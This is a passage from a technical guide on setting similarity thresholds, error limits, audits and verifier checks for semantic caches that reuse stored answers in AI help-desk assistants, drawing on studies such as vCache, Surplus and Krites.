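Xin and Abouelseoud combine the annotator's judgements with the model's and estimate that 81% to 88% of high-scoring matches labelled wrong were reusable. Their correction lowers the overall error rate for chat at a threshold of 0.97 from 5.2% to 0.95%, which means that about 1.3% of reused answers were wrong instead of 7%. Applying their estimate for search in the same way would reduce the share of reused answers that were wrong there from 17% to about 2%.

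These corrected figures may be too low, because the correction removes false errors but doesn't add errors that the labels missed. Of 12 matches labelled right in the same check, the annotator judged two only partly reusable. Twelve matches are far too few to estimate a rate, but if even 5% of the answers labelled right were incomplete, that would be more than the 1.3%. The check also relied on a single annotator, who worked mainly from Chinese translations of the questions.

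Xin runs a company that sells verification for caches and would have benefited from an inflated error rate for plain thresholds. The check lowered that rate and led to the withdrawal of one of the paper's favourable results, which makes the finding more credible.

Below 0.97, the labels err in both directions. In a random sample of 150 matches that scored between 0.80 and 0.97, the annotator judged the following:

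| Dataset | Labelled wrong, but reusable | Labelled right, but not reusable |
|---|---|---|
| Chat prompts | 12% | 4% |
| Search queries | 40% | 12% |
| Quora questions | 16% | 12% |

Each percentage comes from only 25 matches. The Quora row is especially doubtful because that dataset has no real answers to judge. Another 44 of the 150 matches were partly reusable.

An operator's own labels can go wrong in the same way if staff judge whether two questions share a topic instead of whether the approved answer fits the new question. If staff label good matches "wrong", the operator sets the threshold too high and staff get questions they didn't need to see. Labelling bad matches "right" is more dangerous because the operator then sets the threshold too low, and the assistant reuses answers that don't fit. A second person should relabel a sample of matches with each label, especially the "wrong"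 ones with the highest scores and the "right" ones close to the threshold.

### How much right and wrong matches overlap

A threshold can work only if right matches tend to score higher than wrong ones. Schroeder and colleagues found heavy overlap between the two groups in a classification dataset, where their average scores were 0.84 and 0.85. If scores overlapped this much for all questions, no threshold would help.

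Classification is an unusually hard case, though. One classification task is to decide whether a film or television review is favourable, answering "yes" or "no". Noshad and colleagues describe a favourable review of a crime drama whose nearest match, an unfavourable review of a similar drama, needed the opposite answer.

The method also makes the overlap look worse than it is. Schroeder and colleagues' system recorded whether a match was right only when it called the language model for a new answer, not when it was confident enough to reuse a stored one. The plot therefore leaves out many of the matches that were easiest to judge.

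On their chat dataset, the score was much more informative. The share of correct matches was low at low scores, rose steeply in the middle and levelled off near 100% at the top, so a threshold makes sense for traffic like that. Operators can see which pattern their own traffic follows by plotting the share of correct matches in each band of scores. If the line is nearly flat, changing the threshold will achieve little, and the assistant needs better embeddings, stricter eligibility rules or another way to check matches.

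### Why a borrowed threshold fails

Similarity scores fall in different ranges for different embedding models. In *Which Eviction Policy Should an LLM Cache Use?* (2026), random pairs of questions score about 0 on average with MiniLM but between 0.69 and 0.76 with gte-base. A threshold of 0.55, the median score of MiniLM's nearest matches, would match almost any question with any other if used with gte-base.

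The study handles this by finding the score with the same rank among gte-base's nearest matches, which is 0.85. That is a sensible starting point when changing models because it keeps coverage about the same, but precision can still change because the two models may rank different matches highest. The study does not claim that either threshold produces valid answers. After any change of embedding model, including an update from its supplier, the operator has to embed the stored questions again, repeat the replay and choose a new threshold. The human labels remain valid for any question-answer pair that the new model also matches.

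*What Does a Cosine of 0.8 Mean?* (2026) converts scores more carefully, by fitting a curve for each embedding model that translates the raw score into the similarity rating people would give the same pair of sentences. A single threshold on the converted scale selects pairs with nearly the same precision, whichever model produced the score. But the ratings measure similarity, so the converted score still doesn't give the chance that an answer is right.

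Even with the same model, a threshold that works for one organisation may fail for another because fewer of its questions have a right answer in the store. Let π be the share of questions whose nearest stored answer is right, r the share of those that score above the threshold, and f the share of the other questions that also score above it. Then

$$\text{precision}=\frac{\pi r}{\pi r+(1-\pi)f}$$

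Suppose the threshold admits 80% of right matches and 5% of wrong ones. If half of 1,000 questions have a right match, the assistant reuses 400 right answers and 25 wrong ones, a precision of 94%. If only a tenth do, it reuses 80 right answers and 45 wrong ones, and precision falls to 64%, even though the embedding model is equally good in both cases.

For this reason, Baral and colleagues recommend tuning on data with the same share of right matches as the live service. A test set with equal numbers of matching and non-matching pairs is easy to build, but it will make the threshold look much safer than it is for a new store with few entries. Replaying the operator's own questions automatically gives roughly the right proportions.

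### Turning scores into probabilities

Calibration replaces the raw score with an estimate of the probability that the stored answer is right. If the estimates are well calibrated, about 90% of the matches given a probability of 0.90 really are right. A common method, Platt scaling, fits an S-shaped curve to the labelled matches:

$$p=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(as+b)}}$$

Here s is the similarity score, and software chooses a and b so that the curve fits the labels as closely as possible. The invented replay above would be consistent with a = 60 and b = −55, which gives these probabilities:

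| Score | 0.92 | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.98 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Estimated chance that the answer is right | 0.55 | 0.80 | 0.88 | 0.93 | 0.96 | 0.98 |

With the curve, the operator can set the threshold more precisely. As a group, the answers between 0.95 and 0.98 fell short of the required 94%, but those near the top of the range were good enough. On the curve, the threshold is about 0.963 for a £200 mistake and about 0.922 for a £20 one. The operator should check the curve on the later period by grouping matches with similar estimates and comparing each group's estimates with the share of its matches that people labelled right.

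Calibration doesn't improve the ranking of the matches, though, because it keeps them in the same order. Baral and colleagues showed this by applying Platt scaling and a related method to four rerankers, models that rescore the candidates a search has found. The area under the coverage–precision curve didn't change for any of them, and calibration made no new combination of coverage and precision achievable.

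A score can be perfectly calibrated and still be useless. If 45% of all matches are right, software that gives every match a probability of 0.45 is correct on average but doesn't help choose between them. Baral and colleagues found only a weak relationship between a model's calibration and how well it kept its precision as coverage rose.

Calibration therefore adds little for a cache that has a single threshold and assigns no weights to errors. It matters more when the fallback is a person and the required probability changes with the topic and the queue, because calibration lets the operator adjust the threshold without repeating the replay.

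### Separate thresholds for different kinds of question

The same similarity score can be more reliable for one topic than for another in the same store. Billing questions are often close together, while parking questions have fewer near neighbours, so a billing match that scores 0.96 may be right 85% of the time and a parking match with the same score 98% of the time.

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Category-Aware Semantic Caching for Heterogeneous LLM Workloads*, argue for separate thresholds for different categories because a single threshold accepts false matches where questions are crowded together and rejects good paraphrases where they are far apart. They also report coverage of 40–60% in categories with a lot of repetition, such as programming questions, and 5–15% in those where questions rarely recur or answers change quickly.

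The operator can fit a separate calibration curve for each category and then apply a bar that reflects how serious a mistake would be there. Unlike a single curve for the whole store, separate curves can change the ranking of matches. A parking match with a similarity of 0.95 may rank ahead of a billing match at 0.97, so the assistant can reuse more answers with the same number of errors.

The operator should lower each category's threshold until the next answers it would add no longer meet the bar, rather than aim for equal precision in every category, even where mistakes are equally harmful. Suppose parking answers are 99% right overall and billing answers 95%. If the operator loosened the parking threshold until parking also fell to 95%, the last answers added might be right only 70% of the time.

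The number of labels limits how finely an operator can divide the store. If a category has 20 labelled matches and all are right, the true error rate could still be as high as 14%. An operator needs 49 right answers in a row to be 95% confident that more than 94% are right, and more labels than that if any answer is wrong. Small categories should share a curve with others that have a similar density of questions, and any that are still too small should keep a strict threshold until staff have labelled more matches.

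Software that sorts questions into categories also makes mistakes. If it files a question about medication under "appointments", the assistant applies a similarity threshold meant for less serious errors. It is safer to set the category when someone approves the entry, as with the cost band.

Each stored answer could even have its own threshold, as in Schroeder and colleagues' system. In their classification dataset, the best threshold for individual entries ranged from 0.71 to 1.0. An entry that matches questions often might collect enough labels to set its own threshold within weeks, but one that matches a single question a month would need about four years to collect 49 labels.

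## Holding wrong answers below a set limit

A threshold that gave 3% wrong answers in a labelled sample may give 6% once the assistant is live, because the sample happened to contain unusually few errors. An operator who has promised that at most 5% of reused answers will be wrong needs to know how many answers people must review to support that promise, and how to keep it as the questions change.

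### How many answers to review

The operator takes a random sample of the answers that the threshold would reuse, and people mark each one right or wrong. Cho and Sun then apply an exact binomial test, which asks how likely so few errors would be if the true error rate were right at the limit. For n reviewed answers, k of them wrong, and a limit α on the share of reused answers that are wrong, that probability is

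$$\sum_{i=0}^{k}\binom{n}{i}\alpha^i(1-\alpha)^{n-i}$$

At 95% confidence, the operator approves the threshold only if the result is 5% or less. With no errors, the sum reduces to (1 − α)ⁿ. For a 5% limit, 0.95⁵⁸ is 0.051 and 0.95⁵⁹ is 0.048, so 59 right answers in a row are enough and 58 are not. Each error the operator wants to allow for makes the sample larger:

| Wrong answers allowed | Reviews needed for a 5% limit | Chance of passing if 2% are really wrong | Reviews needed for a 1% limit |
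|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59 | 30% | 299 |
| 1 | 93 | 44% | 473 |
| 2 | 124 | 55% | 628 |
| 4 | 181 | 70% | 913 |

A sample of 59 answers is quick to review, but it often leads the operator to reject a good threshold. If 2% of reused answers are wrong, which is well within the limit, the operator will still find at least one error in the sample 70% of the time, and one error is enough to reject the threshold. With 181 reviews, the operator can find four errors and still approve it.

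The operator has to fix the sample size before looking at any labels. If the operator reviews 59 answers and extends the sample to 93 whenever one is wrong, hoping to find no more errors, a threshold with a true error rate of 5% would pass about 7.5% of the time instead of 5%. Further extensions would raise that rate.

The test also requires that every answer that qualifies for reuse under the threshold have the same chance of being reviewed. Samples from narrow score bands, used to draw a calibration curve, don't meet this condition because they contain too many borderline matches.

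The operator needs more labels as the true error rate gets closer to the limit, roughly in proportion to the inverse square of the gap. In a simulation by Cho and Sun with a 10% limit, approving a suitable rule at least 90% of the time took 600 labels when the rule's true error rate was 5% and 16,300 when it was 9%. They prove that no method can avoid this growth, even by choosing carefully which answers to review. An operator struggling to get a threshold approved may therefore do better to raise the threshold slightly than to collect more labels.

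### Testing several thresholds

If an operator tests ten thresholds at 95% confidence and all ten are slightly too loose, each has up to a 5% chance of passing by luck. If the tests are independent, the chance that at least one passes could be as high as 40%. An even Bonferroni correction divides the 5% by ten, so the operator tests each threshold at 99.5% confidence. If the limit on wrong answers is 5% and the reviewers find no errors, each threshold then needs 104 reviews instead of 59.

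Cho and Sun use a less wasteful correction called weighted Holm. The operator gives each candidate a share of the 5% before seeing any labels. When one candidate passes, its share is split among the others, which makes the remaining tests slightly easier to pass. Testing stops at the first failure.

With an answer store, one label can count towards several thresholds. A match that scores 0.97 gets the same stored answer at every threshold up to 0.97, so a reviewer needs to mark it only once. Choosing one threshold on older traffic and testing only that one on later traffic is simpler still. The operator then doesn't need to correct for testing several thresholds, and 59 reviews with no wrong answers are enough again.

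### A good rule that seldom passed

Cho and Sun tried their method on 8,495 questions about company financial reports, using newly generated answers instead of stored ones. One language model wrote an answer, a stronger model scored it, and the first model could revise it, up to a total of ten attempts. Cho and Sun tested 30 release rules, each pairing one of three minimum scores with a limit of one to ten attempts. They required 90% confidence that at most 5% of released answers were wrong.

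With 1,000 labels, the system released answers to an average of 2.50% of questions, and with 5,000 labels it released answers to 24.17%. About 1.20% of the released answers were wrong, however many labels the system had.

Those averages combine trials that approved a rule with trials that approved none. One rule released an answer only if it received a perfect score within ten attempts. On 1,000 fresh questions, it released 250 answers, of which three were wrong. With 1,000 labels, 3 of 30 trials approved this rule and the other 27 approved nothing. With 5,000 labels, 29 trials approved it. The extra labels made this already good rule more likely to pass but didn't improve its answers.

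Five thousand reviews would discourage a help desk, but most of them were needed because 30 rules were tested together. The rules with lower minimum scores released far more answers, so only about one review in eight went to an answer with a perfect score. If the successful rule has a true error rate of 1.2%, an operator who tested it alone with 181 reviews would have about a 93% chance of approving it, even if they required 95% confidence.

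Relying on the scoring model without human labels did not work. Rules that released an answer after three or five consecutive scores of at least 0.90 or 0.95 handled 77% to 87% of questions, but 5.7% to 8.2% of those answers were wrong.

The labels came from the benchmark's answers, with corrections after checks against the financial reports. The study therefore doesn't show how consistently working experts would judge the same answers.

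### A threshold fixed on early traffic

Conformal risk control also turns a labelled sample into a threshold, but it limits wrong answers as a share of all questions, whether or not the assistant reuses an answer. Software replays n labelled questions, counts the wrong reuses k at each threshold, and picks the lowest threshold for which

$$\frac{k+1}{n+1}\le\delta$$

Here δ is the limit, and the extra 1 in the numerator allows for a wrong reuse on the next question. With 1,000 labelled questions and a 1% limit, the threshold can produce at most nine wrong reuses on those questions.

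The binomial test, applied to the same 1,000 questions at 95% confidence, would allow only four wrong answers. It is stricter because it limits the chance of choosing a threshold whose error rate is too high. Conformal risk control keeps the error rate within the limit on average over all the samples an operator might have drawn, so the error rate at any particular threshold can exceed it. The binomial test is more useful to an operator who will set one threshold and keep it for a year.

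Both methods assume that later questions resemble the labelled ones. To test what happens when they don't, Cui, Ma and Tang (2026), in *Semantic Caches for LLM Web Services Leave Their Error Budget Unspent*, set a conformal threshold using the first 10% of each of five question streams and then kept it fixed. On four streams, the threshold kept wrong answers within the limit at all three levels they tried (0.5%, 1% and 2%).

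The fifth stream contained 45,000 classification prompts sorted by class, so the early traffic included only some of the classes. The limit was 1%, but between 11.4% and 12.5% of all prompts received a wrong stored answer. Few help desks would see such an abrupt change, but a product launch could fill the queue with questions unlike any in the labelled sample.

### How vCache decides each question

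vCache, the system that Schroeder and colleagues built, avoids a fixed threshold by learning from each question that goes to the fallback. It also limits wrong answers as a share of all questions, and it works on one entry at a time:

1. The software finds the nearest stored question and its similarity score.
2. It looks up that entry's history, which records the scores of earlier questions that matched it and whether its answer was right for them.
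3. It fits a logistic curve to the history. This is the same S-shaped curve that calibration uses, but each entry has its own.
4. A short history could fit many curves, so the software chooses a pessimistic one and reads off p, a cautious estimate of the chance that the stored answer is right.
5. It calculates a probability of using the fallback and draws a random number to decide.
6. If the fallback answers, the software compares the new answer with the stored one and adds the result to the entry's history.

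The probability in step 5 follows from the limit. A wrong answer goes out only if the software reuses the stored answer and that answer is wrong. If τ is the probability of using the fallback, the chance of both is at most (1 − τ)(1 − p). Keeping this at or below δ requires

$$\tau\ge 1-\frac{\delta}{1-p}$$

With a limit of 1%, the formula gives these values:

| Cautious chance that the stored answer is right | How often vCache must use the fallback |
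|---|---|
| 0.80 | 95% |
| 0.90 | 90% |
| 0.95 | 80% |
| 0.98 | 50% |
| 0.99 or more | Never |

The random draw keeps the overall error rate down, but it doesn't make a stored answer any more likely to be right for the person who gets it. When p is 0.90, one person in ten receives a stored answer, which has a 10% chance of being wrong. The overall error rate stays within the limit because the other nine get answers from the fallback, which vCache counts as right. The draw therefore doesn't help an operator who has promised that few reused answers will be wrong.

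Schroeder and colleagues prove that vCache stays within the limit if questions arrive independently from an unchanging distribution and a logistic curve describes each entry. They give little evidence that the curve fits individual entries. They plotted the two entries with the most labels (42 and 33), and both showed roughly the right shape, as did a plot of all entries combined.

The more practical problem is vCache's slow start. According to Xin and Abouelseoud, who copied its released code line by line, an entry needs six observations before vCache will reuse it. Every entry starts with two artificial observations, so four real questions must go to the fallback first. An entry that matches one question a month would not be reused for four months.

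### How Surplus pools the limit

Cui and colleagues found that 33% to 64% of vCache's decisions on three randomly ordered streams involved entries with fewer than four labels. Partly for this reason, the error rate was only 12% to 55% of the permitted level. vCache also applies the limit to each question separately. If the limit is 1% and a match has a 0.1% chance of being wrong, vCache cannot use the remaining 0.9 percentage points to allow a slightly riskier match for another question.

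Their own system, Surplus, shares both the evidence and the limit. When the fallback confirms that a stored answer suits a differently worded question, Surplus puts the two wordings in one cluster and can use the labels from either for both. If a cluster has too few labels of its own, Surplus uses an estimate from other clusters with a similar number of confirmed answers. It then gives each match a risk score, which is a pessimistic estimate of the chance that the stored answer is wrong.

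The software uses that score only to sort matches into 48 risk bins. For each bin, it counts the matches and uses its labels to estimate how many are wrong. It opens the bins from safest to riskiest and reuses answers only from open bins. It stops opening bins when the expected number of wrong answers, plus a margin for uncertainty, reaches 75% of the limit.

An invented example with three bins, a 1% limit and 1,000 questions shows the difference. For simplicity, it leaves out Surplus's safety margins.

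| Risk bin | Matches | Wrong in this bin | Reused under vCache's formula | Reused with a pooled limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 300 | 0.5% | 300 | 300 |
| Medium | 150 | 2% | 75 | 150 |
| High | 100 | 10% | 10 | 55 |
| Total reused | | | 385 | 505 |
| Expected wrong answers | | | 4 | 10 |

Pooling adds 120 reused answers and stays within the limit of ten errors. But 45 of those answers come from the high-risk bin, where one answer in ten is wrong. If a mistake costs £200, the cost rule requires a 94% chance of being right, so a person should answer all 100 questions in that bin. An operator whose staff can answer questions has no reason to use the whole error limit. Surplus could include a rule that keeps a bin closed when its error rate exceeds what the cost rule allows, although Cui and colleagues did not test this.

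### Random audits and the error ledger

Once an assistant reuses an answer, nobody normally finds out whether it was right. Surplus therefore audits a random share of the questions in open bins by sending them to the fallback anyway. If it audits a share φ and finds A wrong stored answers, the estimated number of wrong answers that went out is

$$\frac{1-\phi}{\phi}\,A$$

With 5% of questions audited, each audited question represents 19 others for which the assistant sent the stored answer. If three audits find a wrong stored answer, the assistant has therefore sent an estimated 3 × 19, or 57, wrong answers.

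Cui and colleagues prove that this estimate is right on average whatever order the questions arrive in, as long as audits are chosen at random. If a stored answer is wrong, an audit catches it with probability φ and adds (1 − φ)/φ to the estimate, for an average of 1 − φ. With probability 1 − φ, the assistant sends the wrong answer and the true count rises by one, which also averages 1 − φ. The proof doesn't depend on similarity scores or curves, so a sudden change in the questions can't bias the estimate.

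A small number of audits gives a very uncertain estimate. If a 5% audit finds three wrong matches, that implies 57 uncaught errors, but the true number could plausibly be anywhere from about 12 to 165. Finding none doesn't prove safety, because a 5% audit would miss all of 58 wrong matches about one time in twenty. Surplus audits 20%, so it would be expected to catch 12 of 60 wrong matches. That would imply 48 uncaught errors, with a plausible range of about 25 to 84.

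The error ledger compares the errors so far with the number the limit allows. It keeps two running totals of errors, one from the audits and one from the estimated error rates of the bins, and uses the larger. If that total exceeds the allowance, Surplus closes bins until the allowance has grown to match it. Surplus recalculates every 100 decisions and can close any number of bins at once, but opens no more than three at a time.

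### Results across five streams

Cui and colleagues tested three limits on each of five streams, for 15 combinations. Surplus stayed within the limit in every run of every combination, and its worst error rate was 84% of the limit. vCache stayed within the limit in 14 combinations. It failed on the sorted classification stream, where its worst run exceeded a 2% limit by 43%. No other method stayed within the limit in more than 12 combinations.

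On the three streams in random order, Surplus also reused 40% more answers than vCache. But on the sorted stream with a 1% limit, vCache reused answers for more questions (38.9%, against 36.4% for Surplus) and stayed within the limit there too.

Cui and colleagues prove that the audit estimate is right on average, but they don't prove that Surplus will stay within the limit. The support for that comes from their tests. Surplus still held the limit when they removed either the ledger or the labels from closed bins alone, but when they removed both, it exceeded the limit by up to 23% on the sorted stream.

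Dividing the error rates by coverage shows how often the reused answers themselves were wrong with a 1% limit:

| Stream | Method | Coverage | Wrong, share of all questions | Wrong, share of reused answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat prompts | vCache | 16.4% | 0.12% | 0.7% |
| | Surplus | 25.5% | 0.52% | 2.0% |
| Classification | vCache | 17.4% | 0.50% | 2.9% |
| | Surplus | 25.5% | 0.63% | 2.5% |
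| Search queries | vCache | 3.5% | 0.41% | 11.8% |
| | Surplus | 6.9% | 0.66% | 9.6% |

Both systems kept their overall error rate below the set limit on search queries, but about one in ten reused answers was wrong according to the benchmark. A hospital could not accept that for clinical advice, even with a low overall error rate.

### When the fallback is wrong too

vCache treats the fallback model's new answer as the truth. If that answer and the stored one are wrong in the same way, it records a success. If the stored answer is right and the new one is wrong, it records an error. The limit therefore applies to disagreement with the fallback.

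In *Many Steps into One*, Zhou, Rong and colleagues (2026) rebuilt vCache from its published description and ran it with five small language models on questions that required several steps through a database of facts. Between 62% and 92% of the answers vCache reused were wrong when compared with the database, although its limit on wrong answers was set between 1% and 5%.

Most of the errors came from the models, which got only 8% to 38% of the questions right on their own. vCache repeated their answers, including the wrong ones. Zhou and colleagues also used a smaller embedding model than the original system did, and today's leading language models would make far fewer errors. Even so, the result shows that a system with a 1% error guarantee can give mostly wrong answers.

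A simple bound connects the two kinds of error. A final answer can be wrong only if it differs from what the fallback would have said or if the fallback would have been wrong as well. If e is the fallback's error rate over the same questions, then

$$\text{share of people given a wrong answer}\le\delta+e$$

With a 1% limit and staff who get 2% of questions wrong, up to 3% of people could receive a wrong answer.

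The choice of judge also affects how much a system can reuse. On the chat prompts, with a 1% limit, Surplus achieved these levels of coverage:

| Who decided whether a stored answer was right | Coverage |
|---|---|
| Benchmark labels | 25.5% |
| Qwen3-8B, a small language model | About 8.6% |
| Qwen3.8-27B, a larger and newer one | 4.8% |

The questions and the limit were the same each time, and only the standard of correctness changed. An operator who sees a published coverage figure should find out who judged the answers before expecting similar coverage.

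Cui and colleagues found the benchmark's search labels more lenient than their human reviewers, while Xin and Abouelseoud found the labels too strict for high-scoring matches. Both may be right, because Surplus also reuses answers at lower scores, where the labels are sometimes too lenient and sometimes too strict.

### When staff supply the labels

A person can judge a stored answer against the policy, the patient's record or their own training, so human labels can come much closer to the truth than a comparison between two outputs of one model. How close they come depends on what the operator asks. If software compares the stored answer with a doctor's new reply, "10 days" and "2 weeks" will count as a disagreement even if both are acceptable advice. It is better to ask the doctor, "Would the stored answer have been right for this patient?" The doctor should see the stored answer only after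 writing a reply, to avoid approving advice they would not have given.

People also share mistakes. If a whole team has missed a change in the leave policy, its members will approve the old answer and then confirm it in every audit. The best protection is to have a reviewer check some of the audited answers against the source document.

Reviewers' mistakes can weaken a limit or make it almost impossible to meet. If reviewers overlook one wrong answer in five, a set of answers that passes at 5% could really have an error rate of 6.25%. The operator can compensate by testing for 4%, which takes 74 clean reviews instead of 59. Wrongly rejecting good answers does the most harm when the limit is strict. If reviewers reject 1% of good answers, even a set with no wrong answers will appear to have a 1% error rate and will almost never pass a 1% limit.

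Zhou and colleagues saw a similar effect in their own system, which tests stored results before relying on them. Reversing 5% of the verdicts at random almost doubled the number of labels a stored result needed to pass, and reversing 20% nearly quadrupled it.

The biggest change when staff replace a language model as the fallback is the price of each label. With a language model, an audit or a random draw costs pennies and takes a few seconds. Under a 1% error limit, vCache's method would send a person half of all questions whose stored answer has a 98% chance of being right (p = 0.98). If a mistake costs £200, reusing the answer to such a question has an expected cost of £4, while asking a person costs £12. Two people could also ask the same question and, by chance, one would get an instant reply while the other waited until the afternoon, which is hard to justify to the one who waited.

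Auditing 20% of reusable questions is also expensive. If 400 of 1,000 questions have a match above the threshold, staff would answer another 80, which would cost £640 and reduce coverage from 40% to 32%. With a 5% audit, they would answer another 20, which would cost £160.

For routine questions, it makes more sense to send the stored answer at once and have someone review a random sample later. Nobody waits, and reading an answer takes less time than writing one. If the reviewer checks 5% of the answers and finds three wrong, the estimated number of wrong answers sent is 3 ÷ 0.05, or 60. This includes the three the reviewer found, because they had already gone out. Staff can correct those three straight away if the software recorded who received them. When a wrong answer could cause serious harm within hours, someone has to review the answer before it goes out.

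A small organisation that reuses 400 answers a week and audits 5% of them gets 20 labels a week. At that rate, it can support a 5% limit on wrong answers among those it reuses after three weeks, with a planned sample of 59 labels. A 1% limit needs 299 labels, which takes fifteen weeks, even if every answer is right. Until it has enough labels, the organisation can keep the threshold for reuse high and describe the limit as a target.

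## Checking borderline matches before they are reused

A threshold strict enough to keep errors low also sends staff many questions that already have a correct stored answer. In the invented replay of 1,000 questions used earlier to choose a threshold, 280 had a match that scored between 0.92 and 0.98. The stored answer was right for 234 of these, so sending them all to staff would waste time, but reusing every answer would give 46 people a wrong one. A second check can separate many of the good matches from the bad ones.

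### Two thresholds instead of one

Under a three-way policy, the assistant reuses the stored answer when the similarity score reaches an upper threshold and escalates when it falls below a lower one. The scores in between are the borderline zone. There, a verifier, which is a model that judges whether a stored answer fits a new question, makes the decision. If s is the similarity score, V the verifier's score and θ the lowest verifier score that counts as approval, the rule is

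$$\text{decision}=\begin{cases}\text{reuse} & \text{if } s\ge\tau_{\text{high}}\\ \text{reuse if } V\ge\theta,\ \text{otherwise escalate} & \text{if } \tau_{\text{low}}\le s<\tau_{\text{high}}\\ \text{escalate} & \text{if } s<\tau_{\text{low}}\end{cases}$$

Suppose a verifier approves 90% of good matches and 10% of bad ones. On the same 1,000 questions, different pairs of thresholds would give these results:

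| Upper threshold | Lower threshold | Reused without a check | Checked | Approved | Total reused | Wrong among reused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.98 | 0.95 | 220 | 180 | 149 | 369 | 6 (1.5%) |
| 0.98 | 0.92 | 220 | 280 | 215 | 435 | 9 (2.0%) |
| 0.95 | 0.92 | 400 | 100 | 66 | 466 | 23 (4.9%) |

Moving the lower threshold from 0.95 to 0.92 adds 100 checks and 66 reused answers, of which three are wrong. Moving the upper threshold from 0.98 to 0.95 removes 180 checks and adds 31 reused answers, but adds 14 errors because bad matches in that range are no longer checked. With a single threshold of 0.95, the assistant would reuse 400 answers, of which 20 would be wrong.

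The cost rule can set both thresholds. The upper one belongs where a match is likely enough to be right without a check, which was about 0.963 on the earlier calibration curve when a mistake costs £200. The lower one belongs where even an approved match stops being good enough. If p is the chance that the stored answer is right before the check, and the verifier approves a share a of good matches and b of bad ones, approval changes the odds to

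$$\frac{p}{1-p}\times\frac{a}{b}$$

If a is 0.9 and b is 0.1, approval multiplies the odds by nine. A match then needs p of at least 0.64 to reach the required 0.94 after approval, which puts the lower threshold at about 0.926. This calculation assumes the verifier works equally well at every score, so an operator should test it separately at the top and bottom of the zone.

### Checking after the reply has gone out

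A check can run before the customer gets a reply (synchronous) or afterwards (asynchronous). Krites, which Singh and colleagues built at Apple, checks afterwards so that nobody waits for the verifier. It has one store of curated answers and another of answers that a language model wrote for earlier users.

For example, the question "What's the word on my dog having honey?" scores just too low to match the curated entry "Can my dog have honey?", so the user gets a reply from the second store or a new one from the model. In the background, another language model judges whether the curated answer would have been acceptable. If it approves, Krites saves the curated answer under the new wording, so the next person who asks in similar words receives it.

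Singh and colleagues tested this on the chat prompts and search queries that Schroeder and colleagues had assembled. They built the curated store from the first 20% of each shuffled dataset and measured results on the rest. The share of requests that received a curated answer rose from 8.2% to 19.4% for chat and from 2.2% to 8.6% for search. The two stores together answered the same share of requests as before, but more of those answers were curated.

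The simulation used a perfect judge, which approved a match exactly when the two questions had the same label in the dataset. It also set the lower threshold to zero, so every question that missed the curated store went to the judge. These were about 92% of chat requests and 98% of search requests, before any reduction from skipping repeated pairs. A real operator would probably send far fewer questions to the judge and gain less.

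In a separate test with a real judge, Claude Opus 4.5 agreed with people on 99 of 100 sampled pairs. Singh and colleagues do not report how many of those pairs people had accepted. If most were obvious mismatches, the 99% would be little evidence of skill on difficult ones. The DeepSeek model in Xin and Abouelseoud's label check scored only 71% on borderline matches.

Krites saves approved matches, so a wrong approval can affect more than one reply. Singh and colleagues estimate the extra errors as at most the judge's wrong-approval rate times the share of requests answered from saved matches, which was 11.2% for chat. This estimate is correct only if the wrong-approval rate is the share of approved matches that are wrong. Suppose the judge sees 1,000 pairs and approves the 100 that fit, plus nine that don't. Wrong approvals are 0.9% of the pairs judged but 8.3% of the matches saved. If people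 use all the saved matches equally, the 8.3% rate means that about 0.9% of all requests would get a wrong answer, while using the share of pairs judged would give an estimate of only 0.1%.

Saved wordings can also make matches gradually less reliable. Once the honey answer has a second wording, a later question can match that wording alone, and the later question may be further from the one the approver saw. An answer store should therefore search for close matches to each new wording before accepting it, then save it as a link to the original entry, with its scope and expiry date. A separate copy of the answer could remain in use after someone had corrected the original.

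### Checking while the customer waits

Singh and colleagues rejected synchronous checks because an extra model call would slow down many requests. Even a delay of several seconds matters much less when the alternative is waiting for a person, who may take hours to answer.

Xin and Abouelseoud measured how well such checks work. They accepted matches at 0.97 or above without a check, tried six lower thresholds from 0.80 to 0.95, and compared each result with a single threshold that had the same overall error rate. Their verifier was a small cross-encoder, a model that reads two texts together and gives them one score. It read the new question with the stored answer, which plays no part in the similarity score.

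They tested a perfect verifier, the cross-encoder as supplied, and the same cross-encoder after training on labelled matches from each dataset. For both real versions, they chose θ on the earlier half of the borderline matches and measured the results on the later half. The table gives the change in coverage, in percentage points, at an equal error rate:

| Dataset | Perfect verifier, best result | As supplied | After training, best result |
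|---|---|---|---|
| Chat prompts | +20.6 | +0.9 to +3.1 | +6.9 |
| Search queries | +27.9 | −1.7 to 0.0 | +2.3 |
| Quora questions | +11.3 | −0.5 to 0.0 | +0.9 |

The supplied model did harm on search because it ranked matches less accurately than the similarity score it was meant to improve on. Among the top-ranked 5% of borderline search matches, 73.2% were right when ranked by similarity and 67.5% when ranked by the model. The model was trained on web searches to recognise relevant passages, but a relevant passage may not answer the question. For example, instructions for cancelling a subscription are relevant to a question about pausing one. Xin and Abouelseoud suspect that short keyword queries also differ too much from the model's training data. Some of the apparent harm may also come from the faulty search labels described earlier.

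Each check took only about 33 milliseconds. With the widest borderline zone, 27% of chat requests and 58% of search requests needed one. Checking more matches did not help. When Xin and Abouelseoud raised the upper threshold to 0.99, the supplied verifier's best result fell below the single threshold's result by 1.2 points on chat and 1.5 points on search. Nearly all the matches between 0.97 and 0.99 were good, so the verifier could do little there except reject some good ones.

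Giving the verifier the second-closest entry whenever it rejected the closest added 0.8 points of coverage on average on chat, with no clear rise in errors. A second candidate also gives a weak verifier another chance to approve a wrong entry, and on search, errors rose significantly at 19 of 36 settings while coverage rose by 1.2 points.

### What training a verifier requires

After training, the verifier beat the single threshold at all 18 calibrated points, six on each dataset. Its AUC, the chance that it ranks a good match above a bad one, rose from 0.72 to 0.88 on chat, from 0.60 to 0.71 on search and from 0.63 to 0.74 on the Quora questions. Training took 43 minutes on an ordinary processor for chat and less than six minutes for search.

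The coverage gains may be somewhat overstated. Xin and Abouelseoud trained the verifier on the first 70% of the borderline matches but measured coverage on the second half, so the two sets appear to overlap. The AUC figures are better evidence that training helped, because they come from the final 30%, which was held out of training.

A verifier that beats a threshold may also still be too inaccurate to use. In an after-the-fact comparison of all settings, the trained verifier had its largest lead over search at a setting where it reused answers for 50.3% of requests and gave wrong answers to 10.8% of all requests. About one in five reused answers was therefore wrong, according to the dataset's imperfect labels. An operator still has to test the approved answers against the required probability or error limit.

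To see how many labels a verifier needs, Xin and Abouelseoud trained it on samples of different sizes. The table gives the change in AUC:

| Dataset | 50 examples | 200 | 1,000 | 4,000 | All (about 11,000 to 60,000) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
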